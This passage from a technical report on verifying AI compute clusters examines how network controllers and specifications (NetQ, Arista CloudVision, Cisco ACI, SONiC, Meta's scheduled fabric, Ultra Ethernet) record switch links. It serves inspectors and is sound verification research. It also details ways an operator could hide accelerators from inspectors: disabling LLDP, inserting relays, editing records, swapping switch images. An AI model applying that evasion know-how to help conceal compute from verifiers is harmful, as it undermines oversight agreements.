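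On a multiplane network, a provider has good reason to report groups of switches. NET01 suggests an ordered list such as leaf, spine, core, which fits a tree in which each server has one switch above it at each tier. Suppose instead that the eight NICs of server 1 all connect to leaf 1 in plane A and to leaf 1 in plane B, so that the server has 16 links to two leaves, with four spines above them. The provider would naturally report something like "leaf group 1, spine group 1", which would be equally correct if the cluster had one plane or if the operator had added a fifth leaf. NVIDIA's Topograph software reduces NetQ's own data in a similar way when it turns the network graph into a tree for a scheduler.

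A tenant can work out from such answers which of its servers are supposed to be close together. It can also test this roughly by timing messages between them, since messages between servers under the same leaf should usually be faster. It can't count the switches, planes or cables, and it learns nothing about servers that the provider leaves out, such as those of other customers. A companion requirement, NET02, concerns which servers share an NVLink domain, a group of GPUs joined by NVIDIA's short-range connections, which bypass the Ethernet switches.

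A verifier would be in much the same position as the tenant, but with more reason to doubt the answers. A provider gains little by misleading a customer about which servers are close together, but it may gain a lot by making a cluster look small to a verifier. NET01 doesn't require a signature, so the verifier would have only the provider's word that the answers are true. Still, if a provider had declared two groups of servers to be separate clusters, and its interface returned the same core identifier for both, the contradiction would give an inspector grounds to ask to see the wiring.

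## Arista CloudVision and Cisco Nexus: controllers supplied by the switch maker

A cluster without NVIDIA's switches may use another switch maker's controller instead of NetQ. Arista sells CloudVision, and Cisco sells Nexus Dashboard, Nexus Hyperfabric and the Application Policy Infrastructure Controller (APIC). Although the maker writes the software, the operator registers each switch with the controller. Any map these products produce therefore starts from the operator's list of switches.

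### The data behind CloudVision's map

Arista's switches run an operating system called EOS, whose programs keep their current state in a shared store. An agent on each switch sends every change to CloudVision, with a timestamp, over an encrypted connection. Arista's *Monitoring Like It's 1995?*, a 2025 product brief, says this is roughly equivalent to running up to 2,000 inspection commands continuously. The data include port status, traffic counters, configuration and connected endpoints. Each switch sends 25 to 200 kilobits per second, so the six switches in the example would send at most 1.2 megabits per second.

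Older monitoring software polls each switch every few minutes and misses whatever happens in between. If the operator unplugs a hidden leaf before an inspection and reconnects it afterward, the LLDP tables won't list it during the visit, but CloudVision's history should show two spine ports going down and coming back up. The cloud version keeps up to 90 days of history, about the interval between reports under the 2024 US proposal. Finding the event could still take work. Arista's *AI Networking* mentions a large AI deployment with about 15,000 network events a day, or 1.35 million in 90 days.

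Arista's statement that the agent captures every change comes from a sales brief. The same brief says users can limit the agent's sending rate but doesn't explain what happens to changes above the limit.

### How CloudVision draws links

CloudVision's map covers devices that run LLDP, which Arista's *Topology View* describes as Arista switches and their connected neighbors. Users can view the map live or at an earlier time. It also includes several kinds of tunnel, according to Arista's *CloudVision Topology*. A tunnel carries packets between two devices through any switches between them, so a line on the map may not represent a cable. The software connects two devices if they share at least one link and lists the individual links in a side panel, so an inspector who counts lines could miss parallel cables.

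The software infers each device's role and position from its connections and the capabilities it announces over LLDP, and sometimes gets them wrong. Arista's *Topology Layout Pane* gives the example of a leaf called athens, which has no servers yet and was misclassified as an edge switch. The user corrects this by choosing "leaf" from a menu. The user can also group devices by data center by typing a name such as "New York" or "San Francisco" into a field. The software doesn't check where the switches are, so an inspector can't rely on these groups to tell which chips are in the same place.

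Users can also filter the map to show only devices with certain tags or to hide the management networks, according to Arista's *Topology Overview*. A screenshot may therefore leave out equipment that is in CloudVision's data.

None of these settings adds or deletes a link in the underlying records. An operator who wanted to remove a link from the records would more likely change what the switches report, for example by turning off LLDP. An inspector should still ask for the neighbor records as well as the picture. Programs can fetch data from CloudVision through the interfaces described in Arista's *Telemetry Platform Components*. The encryption Arista describes protects data in transit from the switch to CloudVision, but it leaves no signature on the records for an inspector to check later.

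### Server NICs and other makers' switches

CloudVision can extend beyond the leaf switch to the server. In 2024, Intelligent Data Centres published Arista's announcement of an agent that extends EOS to the NICs attached to its switches. The agent runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 SuperNIC or on the server, and lets the switch configure and monitor the server's end of the network. A later announcement, in APMdigest, lists NIC errors among the data that CloudVision analyzes. In the example, agents on every server could provide a second report for each of the 32 server links. However, the operator has to install the agents and also controls the servers they run on.

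CloudVision also has a dashboard that connects each training job with the servers and switches it uses, which Arista's Praful Bhaidasna described in an April 2026 talk summarized by Tech Field Day. To make these connections, CloudVision can take in data from job schedulers. If the scheduler data showed a job on 40 accelerators and the map showed only 32, the inspector would have reason to look for the other 8. An operator hiding those 8 could avoid this by not connecting the scheduler.

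CloudVision uses a separate program, called a sensor, for switches from other makers such as Cisco. According to Arista's deployment guide, the sensor collects data from these switches through SNMP, an older management protocol, and sends them to CloudVision. SNMP relies on polling, so it can miss brief changes. The operator has to add each switch as a data source. Without the sensor, a Cisco switch could still appear on the map as the LLDP neighbor of an Arista switch, but CloudVision would not have the Cisco switch's own neighbor table.

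Administrators can require a certificate from the agent on each Arista switch. Arista says this stops unauthorized software from impersonating an enrolled switch. CloudVision gives the switch a new certificate when a user registers it, so the certificate ties the data to an enrollment the operator carried out. In the cloud version, the customer also adds the users and switches, according to Arista's quick-start guide.

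The cloud version's advantage for an inspector is that Arista holds the history. If a treaty or contract allowed it, Arista could give the inspector a copy directly, which would leave the operator less opportunity to edit it. Arista could also compare the switches' timestamps with when the data arrived. Neither step would help with a switch that never sent data.

### Which Cisco controller runs an AI cluster

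Cisco's three controllers are easy to confuse. Nexus Dashboard runs on the owner's premises, and Nexus Hyperfabric is a cloud service. APIC controls Application Centric Infrastructure (ACI), a design in which administrators set policies centrally and the controller applies them to the switches.

In July, Cisco (2026) published a reference design for clusters with AMD's GPUs and NICs. The owner manages all the cluster's networks with either Nexus Dashboard or Nexus Hyperfabric, and the servers with a separate product, Intersight. The design doesn't mention APIC. Some owners may still run AI workloads on ACI, but an inspector shouldn't assume that a Cisco AI cluster has ACI's protections.

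The design doesn't explain how Nexus Dashboard or Hyperfabric discovers links, and it doesn't mention signed records. It does describe the wiring in detail, and the wiring affects how much a missing switch would hide. The basic unit has 512 GPUs in 64 servers, with 8 leaf switches and 4 spine switches. In the usual layout, called rail-optimized, the first GPU of every server connects to the first leaf, the second GPU to the second leaf, and so on. In the alternative, a tree, all eight GPUs of a server connect to the same leaf.

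If one leaf is missing from the controller, the controller's map of a tree fabric omits 8 whole servers, or 64 GPUs. In a rail-optimized unit, the map still includes all 64 servers, because each has seven NICs on other leaves. To hide a server in a rail-optimized unit, an operator has to keep it out of the records of all eight leaves.

In Cisco's design, each server has 8 links to the backend network, 4 to a combined frontend and storage network, and 3 to the management network. One controller can manage all three networks, so an inspector can compare the number of servers in each. A server missing from the backend may still appear in another.

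Cisco advises owners to install all the spines for the planned size at the start, because recabling is slow and requires downtime. This makes a different kind of hiding easier. If an owner plans for 16 units and installs 14, each of the 64 spines has 16 unused ports. Those 1,024 ports are exactly enough to connect two more units, which would add 1,024 GPUs. Unused ports are therefore normal even when the owner is hiding nothing, and an inspector has to check that they are still unused.

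### How ACI admits a switch

ACI has the most thorough admission process of the products covered here, although Cisco's AI design doesn't use it. A thread on Cisco's user forum, *ACI fabric discovery flow*, sets out the steps, here slightly condensed:

1. An administrator sets up the first APIC and enters the fabric's name and a pool of network addresses.
2. The APIC sends LLDP messages to the leaf it is plugged into. Extra fields defined by Cisco contain the APIC's role and the number of the infrastructure VLAN, a virtual network for the fabric's own traffic.
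3. The leaf joins this VLAN and requests an address.
4. The administrator registers the leaf, and the APIC assigns it an address.
5. The leaf passes on address requests from the spines that it has found through LLDP, and the administrator registers the spines.
6. The spines pass on requests from the remaining leaves, which the administrator registers in turn.

In the example, an APIC plugged into leaf 1 would find that leaf first, then the two spines, then leaves 2 to 4. The operator supplies the names and roles on the resulting map when registering switches, since the fields in Cisco's *Node Registration* include the switch's serial number, name, ID and role.

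The LLDP stage has virtually no authentication. According to Cisco's troubleshooting guide, a new switch accepts the first infrastructure VLAN number it receives. If that number comes from a switch that once belonged to another fabric, discovery can fail until someone disconnects the two switches from each other and resets the new one.

Each switch authenticates itself with a certificate that Cisco installs at the factory and that contains the switch's model and serial number. Cisco's manufacturing certificate authority signs it, according to Seils on Cisco's forum. The matching private key is in a tamper-resistant chip. The switch has to use this key to set up an encrypted connection to the APIC, so a device that has only a copy of the certificate can't set one up.

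Cisco's hardening guide describes a setting that determines how much the APIC checks. In permissive mode, the APIC doesn't validate certificates or serial numbers, though an administrator still has to approve each switch. In strict mode, the APIC validates the certificate and compares the serial number in it with the device's. Strict mode has been the default for new fabrics since APIC release 6.1(1), but fabrics upgraded from an older release keep their old setting.

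An honest owner might stay in permissive mode because older switches may need attention before strict mode will accept them. The sample certificate in the troubleshooting guide, for example, was valid for ten years and expired on November 28, 2026. An inspector should also check the certificate's status separately from the switch's, because Cisco (2022) warned that a switch running one particular software release could appear as active without a valid certificate.

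### What the certificate leaves open

In strict mode, a successful check is good evidence that a genuine Cisco switch with a particular serial number has joined the fabric and that an administrator approved it. It does not show which devices the switch is directly connected to, because the encrypted connection can cross several other switches on its way to the APIC. For example, leaf 3's connection might run through spine 1 and leaf 1, and it would succeed whichever port leaf 3 was using.

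Evidence about ports comes from LLDP. The sample messages in the troubleshooting guide include the switch's serial number, but no signature made with the factory key. The APIC therefore has an authenticated serial number from the encrypted connection and an unauthenticated one from LLDP, and it can match them only by comparing the text. If the operator puts a box between leaf 3 and spine 1 that forwards everything, both switches pass the certificate check and the map shows a direct link. The APIC's LLDP messages also contain an authentication cookie field. The guide doesn't explain how it works, but a box that forwards whole messages would forward the cookie too.

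ACI can also run MACsec between leaves and spines, and on links to outside devices. In one mode, a port accepts only encrypted traffic. The administrator has to load the keys first, and could load the same keys into a device placed in the middle of the link.

The check doesn't cover servers. According to Cisco's hardening guide, servers don't usually authenticate to a data-center switch, because owners consider the building secure. ACI supports 802.1X, a standard for authenticating devices before they get network access. A US security checklist, the *Cisco ACI Layer 2 Switch Security Technical Implementation Guide*, requires it for network wall outlets and for devices outside equipment rooms, which leaves out most data-center servers. For devices that don't support 802.1X, the checklist calls for a fallback that identifies them by MAC address, which software can often change.

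ACI offers better protection against altered switch software. Cisco signs the software for its switches and for the APIC, and a chip in each device checks the signature before the software starts, so an operator can't simply install a version that reports false neighbors. To fake neighbors, the operator would have to send false LLDP messages from other equipment, change the settings, or edit the data after it leaves the switches.

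The operator's administrators hold the highest rights on the APIC, so they can use its programming interface to create, change and delete the objects it manages. A neighbor record is probably harder to change than a name, because the switch would report the true value again. An exported copy is easier to edit, since configuration backups are JSON files that anyone can open in a text editor. Cisco recommends encrypting the passwords in these files with a passphrase that the administrator chooses, but describes no signature on the files themselves. Programs can sign their requests to the APIC instead of using a password, but these signatures identify the user to the APIC and don't help an inspector check the APIC's response.

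An inspector could ask for a subscription instead of a backup. The APIC would then send a notice whenever the result of a chosen query changes, for as long as the session lasts. The APIC can also send its logs to a remote server, which Cisco recommends because intruders delete local logs. If the inspector controlled that server, it would be equally hard for the operator to rewrite the logs.

### Switches that nobody enrolled

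Consider an operator who adds leaves 5 and 6 to the example, each with 8 NICs, and never enrolls them. If both leaves connect to both spines, the fabric gains 16 accelerators and 20 links. The operator could also attach the new leaves in less obvious ways:

| How the extra leaves are attached | CloudVision | APIC |
|---|---|---|
| To the spines, with LLDP on | Two extra switches and 4 links, but not the 16 server links | Two switches waiting for registration |
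| To the spines, with LLDP off | Four active spine ports with no neighbor | Spine ports should stay out of service |
| To a server port on an enrolled leaf | A switch where a server should be, or no neighbor | Possibly many addresses behind one port |
| To no enrolled switch | Nothing | Nothing |

CloudVision does reasonably well if LLDP is on, because the enrolled spines report the new leaves as neighbors. An inspector who sees two neighbors that send no data to CloudVision can ask what is connected to them. If LLDP is off, CloudVision's history can at least show how long the four spine ports have carried traffic.

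ACI is stricter because it uses LLDP to decide which ports connect to other switches in the fabric. Turning LLDP off on leaf 5 should therefore stop it from working as a leaf, whereas on an ordinary fabric it only removes a record. The operator could get around this by plugging leaf 5 into a port meant for a server, but its 8 NICs would then share one link, with about an eighth of the usual bandwidth each. The NICs might also show up in ACI's records, because the leaves report to the spines which addresses are behind which ports, and the spines keep a common directory. Eight addresses behind a port that should serve one NIC would look odd, although if leaf 5 worked as a router, the directory might contain only its own address.

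Neither controller can detect the extra servers if their switches have no cable to an enrolled switch, even with strict mode enforced. Those servers still need training data and a way for engineers to manage them. If they use the main cluster's storage or management network, and the same controller covers that network, they may appear on its map. To keep them off every map, the operator has to build separate storage and management networks for them and leave those switches unenrolled too.

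## SONiC and Broadcom switches: fabrics assembled by the operator

An operator can also build a fabric without any switch maker's controller. It buys switches with Broadcom chips from a hardware firm and installs SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud), a free operating system based on Linux. Microsoft and the Open Compute Project developed SONiC for the Azure cloud and released the code in 2016, according to *SONiC Overview* (2026), a guide from the German physics laboratory GSI. SONiC now runs on more than 100 switch models. Azure uses it in AI data centers, and Alibaba Cloud runs it on over 100,000 devices.

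### Inside a SONiC switch

Each maker of switch chips has its own commands for programming its chips. SONiC uses a common set of commands, the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI). According to the SONiC Foundation, the chip maker usually supplies a library that translates these into its own commands. The same operating system can therefore run on chips from Broadcom, NVIDIA or Cisco.

The rest of SONiC consists of containers, which are packages of software that run separately. One handles routing, for example, and another handles LLDP. The containers exchange data through a central database on the switch. According to Cisco's *SONiC Architecture*, a program called lldpd sends and receives LLDP messages, and a second program, lldp_syncd, copies the results into the database. These neighbor records go into a table called LLDP_ENTRY_TABLE, according to SONiC's *SNMP lldpLocManAddrTable and lldpRemManAddrTable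 design*.

The operator can interfere at each step. A single command stops the LLDP service, according to Supermicro's instructions for SONiC switches. OpenConfig's standard data model for LLDP has a setting that omits chosen fields from the messages a device sends. An administrator with full rights can also write directly to the database, and could add an invented neighbor without sending a false message or moving a cable. The copying program might later overwrite the entry, but the operator can stop that program too.

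### Reading the records from outside

An outside collector can read the database through gNMI, a protocol for configuring network devices and receiving data from them. The collector names a database and a table, and requests either a single copy or a subscription. According to SONiC's telemetry documentation, when a collector subscribes to changes, the switch first sends the whole table, then a message marking its end, and after that only the changes. In the example fabric, a collector would need six connections, one per switch.

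SONiC can also report events such as a link going down. If the collector is offline, the switch stores the events and delivers them later. However, the SONiC project warns in its instructions that only one client should use this store. If the operator's own collector already uses it, an inspector's collector may miss events that occur while it is disconnected.

The connection can be encrypted, in which case the switch identifies itself with a certificate. In GSI's sample configuration, the matching private key is an ordinary file on the switch. An operator could copy that file to another computer and use it to impersonate the switch, sending the inspector any neighbor table the operator chose. This is much weaker than Cisco's ACI, which keeps the key in a tamper-resistant chip.

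### What one leaf learns from routing

Each copy of SONiC runs on a single switch, and SONiC comes with no controller for the whole fabric. In large data centers, switches often find paths to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which also connects the networks that make up the internet. *Use of BGP for Routing in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Lapukhov, Premji and Mitchell, 2016) describes a design in which each switch has a BGP session with every switch it is directly connected to. Each switch announces the blocks of addresses it can reach and the path to them, written as a list of numbers that each identify a switch or group of switches. Every leaf has its own number, and all the switches in the top tier share one.

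Suppose the spines in the example have the number 65534 and the leaves have 65001 to 65004. Leaf 1 then has these routes:

| Addresses | Next switch | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Servers on leaf 1 | none (directly connected) | none |
| Servers on leaf 2 | spine 1 or spine 2 | 65534, 65002 |
| Servers on leaf 3 | spine 1 or spine 2 | 65534, 65003 |
| Servers on leaf 4 | spine 1 or spine 2 | 65534, 65004 |

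In a fabric this small, an engineer could work out from the table that each spine has a working connection to every leaf. But the table doesn't show which ports the other leaves use, or whether leaf 2 has one or four cables to spine 1. The servers on each leaf appear only as a block of addresses, which can look the same whether it contains 8 NICs or 16. The links between switches have addresses too, but Lapukhov and colleagues suggest either not announcing them or combining them into larger blocks.

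A third tier hides more, because each switch passes on only its best path to a destination. In one of Lapukhov and colleagues' examples, a leaf has four paths to a distant server, through two middle switches and four top switches, but it receives only two announcements, one from each middle switch. It would receive the same two announcements if there were forty top switches, because the top switches all share a number. Some other routing protocols distribute a map of the links to every switch, but BGP was designed not to, so that a failure in one place causes less work elsewhere.

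Routing tables can still help expose a hidden leaf. If the operator adds leaf 5 and turns off LLDP on its two spine-facing ports, the neighbor records disappear but the routes remain. Leaf 1 needs some route to the 8 new NICs to exchange traffic with them, and by default it would receive an extra block of addresses with a path ending in a new number. The operator could conceal this by having the spines announce one large block that covers all the leaves. Lapukhov and colleagues advise against this because traffic can then vanish when a single link fails, but an operator hiding a leaf might accept that risk.

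### Who builds the map: the case of SAKURAONE

The operator can write its own software to combine the neighbor tables into a map, or buy a third-party controller such as Hedgehog, which configures BGP across a fabric of switches that run Broadcom's edition of SONiC. According to Hedgehog's *Release notes* for a July 2025 version, its agent on each switch also collects laser power readings from the optical transceivers. These readings might help reveal a splitter. As with CloudVision, the operator would run the software.

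*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a working cluster of this kind, owned by the Japanese company SAKURA internet. The cluster has 100 servers with 8 H100s each, and ranked 49th on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2025. Its fabric has 16 leaves and 8 spines, all Edgecore switches that use Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip and run SONiC. The leaves form two pods of eight with rail-optimized wiring, as in Cisco's design, and every leaf connects to every spine.

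The published figures allow a rough estimate of the number of cables. There are 800 server links of 400 Gbit/s. If each pod has 50 servers, a leaf receives up to 20 Tbit/s from them and needs at least 25 links of 800 Gbit/s to the spines. Four cables to each spine would be enough, for a total of 16 × 8 × 4 = 512 switch links. If the NICs send LLDP messages, the switches would hold 800 + 2 × 512 = 1,824 neighbor records.

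This wiring would use all 64 ports on every spine, so the operator couldn't attach a hidden leaf without unplugging something. Each leaf, however, would use only 57 of its 64 ports, and the other seven could serve 14 more NICs. Across all the leaves, that is enough to connect 28 more servers with 224 accelerators at full bandwidth, without any new switches. An inspector of such a cluster should therefore check the unused leaf ports first.

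Konishi and colleagues mostly describe monitoring traffic and faults. They read byte counters on the NICs about once a minute. The switch counters covered whole pods, so they couldn't separate one job from another, and for a job that used both pods, the team had switch counters from only one. The paper mentions neither LLDP nor a map of the links. The company may well have both, since the paper is about how researchers used the cluster, but an inspector couldn't assume that a map was ready.

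The traffic data also show that port loads can differ widely in a cluster with no hidden equipment. In one job, six of a server's eight NIC ports peaked at about 18.9 gigabytes per second and the other two at about 8. An inspector who treated unequal loads as a sign of hidden equipment would have raised a false alarm.

Konishi and colleagues list 21 faults in the first three months of 2025, including five in leaf or spine switches and one in a NIC's transceiver. None was a cable in the wrong port, which is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare once a cluster is in use. Engineers may have corrected some before the count began.

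### Scheduled fabrics: many switches that act as one

Broadcom also makes chips for a different kind of fabric, in which the switches behave like parts of one large switch. Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) describes the version Meta uses for AI training, with Jericho3-AI chips in the leaves and Ramon3 chips in the spines. If the example fabric worked this way, a packet arriving at leaf 1 for a NIC on leaf 3 would wait in a queue for that NIC's port while leaf 1 requested permission from leaf 3 to send it. Leaf 1 would then cut the packet into small pieces, called cells, and spread them across both spines. Leaf 3 would reassemble the packet and deliver it as ordinary Ethernet.

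From outside, these six switches would look like one switch with 32 ports, or 40 if the operator added leaf 5. A cloud company reporting this fabric under NVIDIA's NET01 requirement could reasonably list a single switch.

The spines in such a fabric don't need to route by IP address, so an inspector won't find BGP routes through them on the leaves. According to Meta's description, the usual network protocols also run outside the part of the fabric that carries cells. LLDP may therefore cover the 32 server links but not the 8 links between switches, and an inspector would need to ask how the operator checks those 8 cables.

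The switches exchange information about which leaves they can reach over which links, but this can't replace neighbor records as a list of cables because it can omit working links. When a link fails, other switches stop using some of their working links for the affected destination, so that no switch receives more traffic than it can pass on. In Meta's first example, one cable between a leaf and a fabric switch breaks. Switches in the next tier and in another cluster then stop advertising a path to that leaf on eight links that still work. They choose the links at random, so an inspector can't predict which ones will be missing.

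Meta's own control software holds a more useful record. The switches run FBOSS, Meta's open-source network operating system. Its state database keeps the switches' information synchronized, and every leaf has a session with every other leaf to exchange data such as the addresses of attached devices. In the example, a fifth leaf would need sessions with the other four, so its servers should appear in the database of any one of them. These data would be good evidence of which machines belong to the cluster, but much weaker evidence of which ports the cables connect.

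The software runs on fabrics of about 18,000 GPUs, each made up of four zones with two identical planes per zone. A further tier connects five such fabrics into a region. Meta uses BGP for that tier, and the routers there exchange only combined blocks of addresses, so an inspector who read their routing tables would learn little about individual leaves. Meta controls access to the state database, and Meta's description mentions no signatures on the data.

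Before adopting this design, Meta had tried a central system that calculated each training job's traffic in advance and configured the leaves accordingly. It became too complex as the network grew, and it reacted slowly to failures. An inspector would like operators to have such software because it needs an accurate picture of the fabric, but Meta's experience gives them a reason not to. Meta also announced a "Non-Scheduled Fabric" in *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), so it isn't committed to scheduled fabrics alone.

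### What open code is worth to a verifier

Anyone can read SONiC's source code, and an inspectorate could check how it produces neighbor records or build its own copy. This is more than Arista's or Cisco's own operating systems normally allow. The inspection would stop at the chip maker's proprietary library for controlling the chip. The bigger problem is that the operator chooses what runs on the switch, and it may not be the code the inspectorate has read.

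According to GSI, the community edition of SONiC accepts any compatible image (a complete copy of the operating system), whatever its source. Broadcom's commercial edition checks the image's signature, and Dell's accepts only Dell images. An operator who wants to alter the LLDP software can use the community edition.

The operator also would not have to run the altered version all the time. A SONiC switch can store two images, and an administrator can select one for the next restart only. The operator could therefore start the genuine image before a visit and return to the altered one afterward. During a "warm" restart, the chip keeps forwarding packets while the software changes, so the training job need not stop. An administrator can also replace a single container without restarting the switch, which would allow an altered LLDP service to run inside an otherwise genuine image.

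To rule this out, an inspector would need hardware evidence of which software the switch had started, including the individual containers, and would compare it with a copy built from the published code. This works only if building the same code twice gives identical files. The inspectorate would also have to keep up with a new community release every May and November, as well as the operator's own changes.

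Because SONiC's code is open, an operator and an inspectorate could agree on a service that signs each neighbor record and add it themselves, without waiting for a switch maker to build it. The service would run as another container that reads from the central database. The signing key and the database entries it signs would still need protection from the operator.

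## Ultra Ethernet: what the specification secures

A signing service built on SONiC would cover one operator's cluster, but a specification that many makers follow could bring signed neighbor records to all their products. The obvious candidate for AI clusters comes from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a Linux Foundation project that adapts Ethernet for AI and supercomputing. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began the work in early 2022, and that Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta had joined by the public launch in July 2023. NVIDIA was not among the founders. According to the paper, the consortium had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024.

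The consortium released version 1.0 of its specification on June 11, 2025 (Meanor, 2025, *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*). The current version is 1.0.3, from July 16, 2026. Its release notes list support for faster signaling and many corrections and clarifications.

### A transport that asks little of the switches

The main part of the specification is a new transport protocol to replace RoCE's. RoCE handles loss badly, and it needs packets to arrive in order, which ties each flow to one path. In its default mode, the Ultra Ethernet transport tolerates both loss and out-of-order arrival. Every packet carries its full destination address in the receiver's memory, so the receiver can store packets in whatever order they arrive, and the sender resends only the missing ones. A congested switch can also drop a packet's contents and forward just the header,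 so the receiver can immediately request the missing data.

To spread packets over many paths, the sender puts a number called an entropy value in each one. A switch with several equally good ports picks one by hashing the packet's header, including this value, so changing the value often changes the path. In the example fabric, the 65,536 possible values lead through only two spines, so two random values share a path about half the time. Packets with the same value should take the same path as long as nothing fails, but the NIC doesn't receive any information about which spine they cross.

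Switches need only this kind of load balancing and basic congestion marking, which existing data-center switches commonly have. An operator can therefore run Ultra Ethernet over switches that implement none of its optional features. The specification also allows several separate planes behind one NIC, so an operator could hide accelerators on one plane here too.

### One key for a group of NICs

The Ultra Ethernet specification includes an optional transport security sublayer (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025). It encrypts traffic from one fabric endpoint (roughly, a NIC) to another. A trusted part of the NIC's hardware holds the keys and performs the encryption.

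If every pair of NICs had its own key, the 32 NICs in the example would need 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 keys, and 100,000 NICs would need about 5 billion. The consortium instead puts NICs into groups called secure domains, each with one shared key. A management program, which may be part of the software that launches jobs, admits NICs to a domain, gives them identifiers and distributes the key. The NICs can use the key in three ways:

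- In direct mode, every NIC encrypts with the domain key itself.
- In cluster mode, each sender encrypts with a key that it derives from the domain key and its own identifier or address. The other members hold the domain key too, so they can compute the same result.
- In the client-server arrangement, only the server holds the domain key. Each client receives one derived key and can't read the other clients' traffic.

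The default cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, encrypts each packet's contents and adds a 16-byte tag. The tag covers the contents, the transport headers and the IP addresses, so a receiver can detect and drop a packet if any of these were altered in transit. Congestion marks and shortened packets lack this protection because switches have to change packets to produce them.

The tag protects well against an intruder in the network but is poor evidence for an inspector, because it shows only that someone with the right key produced it. In direct and cluster mode, any member can produce a tag that passes as another member's. An inspector would also need the key to check a recorded packet, and anyone with the key can forge packets with valid tags.

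The management program's list of members is more useful. If the 8 hidden accelerators behind leaf 5 help the 32 declared ones train a model in one secure domain, they need the key to join the encrypted exchange, so the program must have admitted them at some point. The list should also be fairly current, since a key is safe for only a limited number of packets. The consortium's members settled on a limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5, depending on the security assumptions. A NIC that sends 4,096-byte packets at 400 Gbit/s reaches the lower figure in about 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. In cluster mode, however, NICs can derive fresh keys themselves, so they contact the program less often.

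An operator can get around the list in several ways. It runs the management program, so it can edit what the program reports. It can also put the hidden accelerators in a domain of their own for a separate job, or leave their traffic unencrypted, because NICs must support protected and unprotected traffic side by side.

### Why the tag reveals nothing about the path

The consortium calls its approach "zero trust" and treats every switch as a possible attacker. The NICs at the two ends must be able to communicate safely regardless of what lies between them. A design that achieves this gives the same result over any path, but a topology witness needs results that depend on the path.

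A packet from a NIC on leaf 1 to a NIC on leaf 3 normally crosses leaf 1, a spine and leaf 3. If the operator inserts two undeclared switches between leaf 1 and the spine, the tag is still valid, because switches don't add anything to it. If the receiving NIC signed a statement that the packet had arrived intact, the statement would be true of both routes. It would be evidence that the two NICs can reach each other, and so belong to one network, but it wouldn't identify any of the cables between them.

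Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes chip designer Rambus's products for the transport security sublayer alongside MACsec, which protects single links. The article recommends MACsec mainly for long-distance connections and links between data centers. Following this advice would leave most links inside the cluster without link-level protection. The article also presents security as more than an optional add-on, although a maker can omit the sublayer and still comply with the specification.

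### Neighbors that negotiate over LLDP

Two other optional features work on individual links and do involve the switches. With link-level retry, the sending port numbers its frames and keeps copies until the port at the other end acknowledges them. If a frame arrives damaged, the sender resends it and everything after it, which takes microseconds on a short link. With credit-based flow control, the receiving port grants credits for free buffer space, and the sender transmits only when it has enough credits. Opsasnick's *Overview of UEC Link Layer Retry (LLR) and Credit-Based Flow Control (CBFC)* explains that retry repairs damage on the cable, while credits prevent loss from full buffers.

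Both ends of a link have to support a feature before either can use it, and they find this out through extra fields in their LLDP messages. For link-level retry, port 9 of leaf 1 and port 1 of spine 1 would proceed as follows:

1. Each port announces that it wants retry.
2. When a port sees that its neighbor wants retry too, it announces that it has enabled it.
3. Each port waits for its neighbor's "enabled" announcement and then begins.

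A plain LLDP neighbor record in leaf 1's table doesn't show whether leaf 1's messages reached spine 1. In this exchange, however, spine 1 announces "enabled" only after it has received leaf 1's request, so that announcement in leaf 1's table indicates that messages got through in both directions. The consortium also requires these messages to be sent to the nearest-bridge address, and compliant switches don't forward messages sent to that address.

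The exchange is not authenticated. The field for link-level retry is only eight bytes long:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Type and length | 2 bytes | 127 (a field defined by an outside organization) and 6 |
| Organization | 3 bytes | FA-7A-CB, the consortium's number |
| Subtype and version | 1 byte | 0 and 0 |
| Retry wanted | 2 bits | 0 for no, 3 for yes |
| Retry enabled | 1 bit | 0 or 1 |
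| Reserved | 13 bits | Always 0; the receiver ignores them |

The field for credit-based flow control can be up to 214 bytes long, but it holds only buffer sizes, credit limits and similar settings. Neither field has a place for a signature or anything else that depends on a key, so both are as easy to forge as the rest of an LLDP message. The specification's security advice on this exchange covers which managers may read or change the stored data. Yet the consortium expects managers to use the same data to map the network and the features of each link.

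Negotiation adds a small drawback to hiding a switch. If the operator turns off LLDP on leaf 5's ports, the spines should treat leaf 5 as not supporting the optional features. Xena Networks' *Link Negotiation* describes test equipment that reacts this way when a neighbor stops sending LLDP messages. The links still work as ordinary Ethernet, but without retry and credits. The operator can avoid this loss by configuring the features by hand, which the specification allows.

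Link-level retry might also expose a crude relay. If the operator put a modified switch between leaf 3 and spine 1 that forwarded LLDP messages unchanged, the two ports would agree to use retry. But the acknowledgments travel as special signals below the frame level, which an ordinary switch wouldn't forward, so retry should fail to start. A relay that ran retry separately on each side would avoid this failure, since the signals involve no key. The inspector would also still be relying on the operator's switches to report whether retry was working.

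### No device identity, and no plan for one

A verifier would want each message to come from a device with a known hardware identity. The specification identifies a NIC by its IP address and, within a secure domain, by an identifier that the management program assigns. The operator chooses both. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists attestation, endpoint authentication and key distribution as out of scope, but assumes that somebody has attested the trusted part of every NIC. Each maker can meet this assumption in its own way, so an inspector might need a different procedure for each brand of NIC. The Consortium makes no such assumption about switches.

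The contents list of version 1.0.3 has no section on device certificates, attestation or a signed report of the topology. According to its release notes, version 1.0.2 added no technical requirements, and none of the changes in 1.0.3 concerns these subjects. Little has been published about plans for later versions. Hoefler and colleagues write that these may cover frontend networks and the short connections between nearby accelerators, and may draw more measurements from switches. BTW Media describes management, storage and debugging as further areas of work, and neither source mentions signed discovery.

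Adding a field for a signature would be easy. The consortium has used two of the 32 subtype numbers available under its organization number and reserved one for expansion, which leaves 29. A signature would fit, and older devices would ignore the new field. The consortium notes that makers can often add its existing fields through software alone, but signing would also require each device to have a protected key, a certificate from its maker, and a way to stop the software from choosing what the key signs.

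NICs may be closer than switches to being able to sign reports about their links. A NIC that implements the security sublayer must already have a secure place for keys, separate from the programs on the server. If manufacturers also put a signing key there, the server end of a link, which now usually provides worse evidence than the leaf switch, could provide better evidence.

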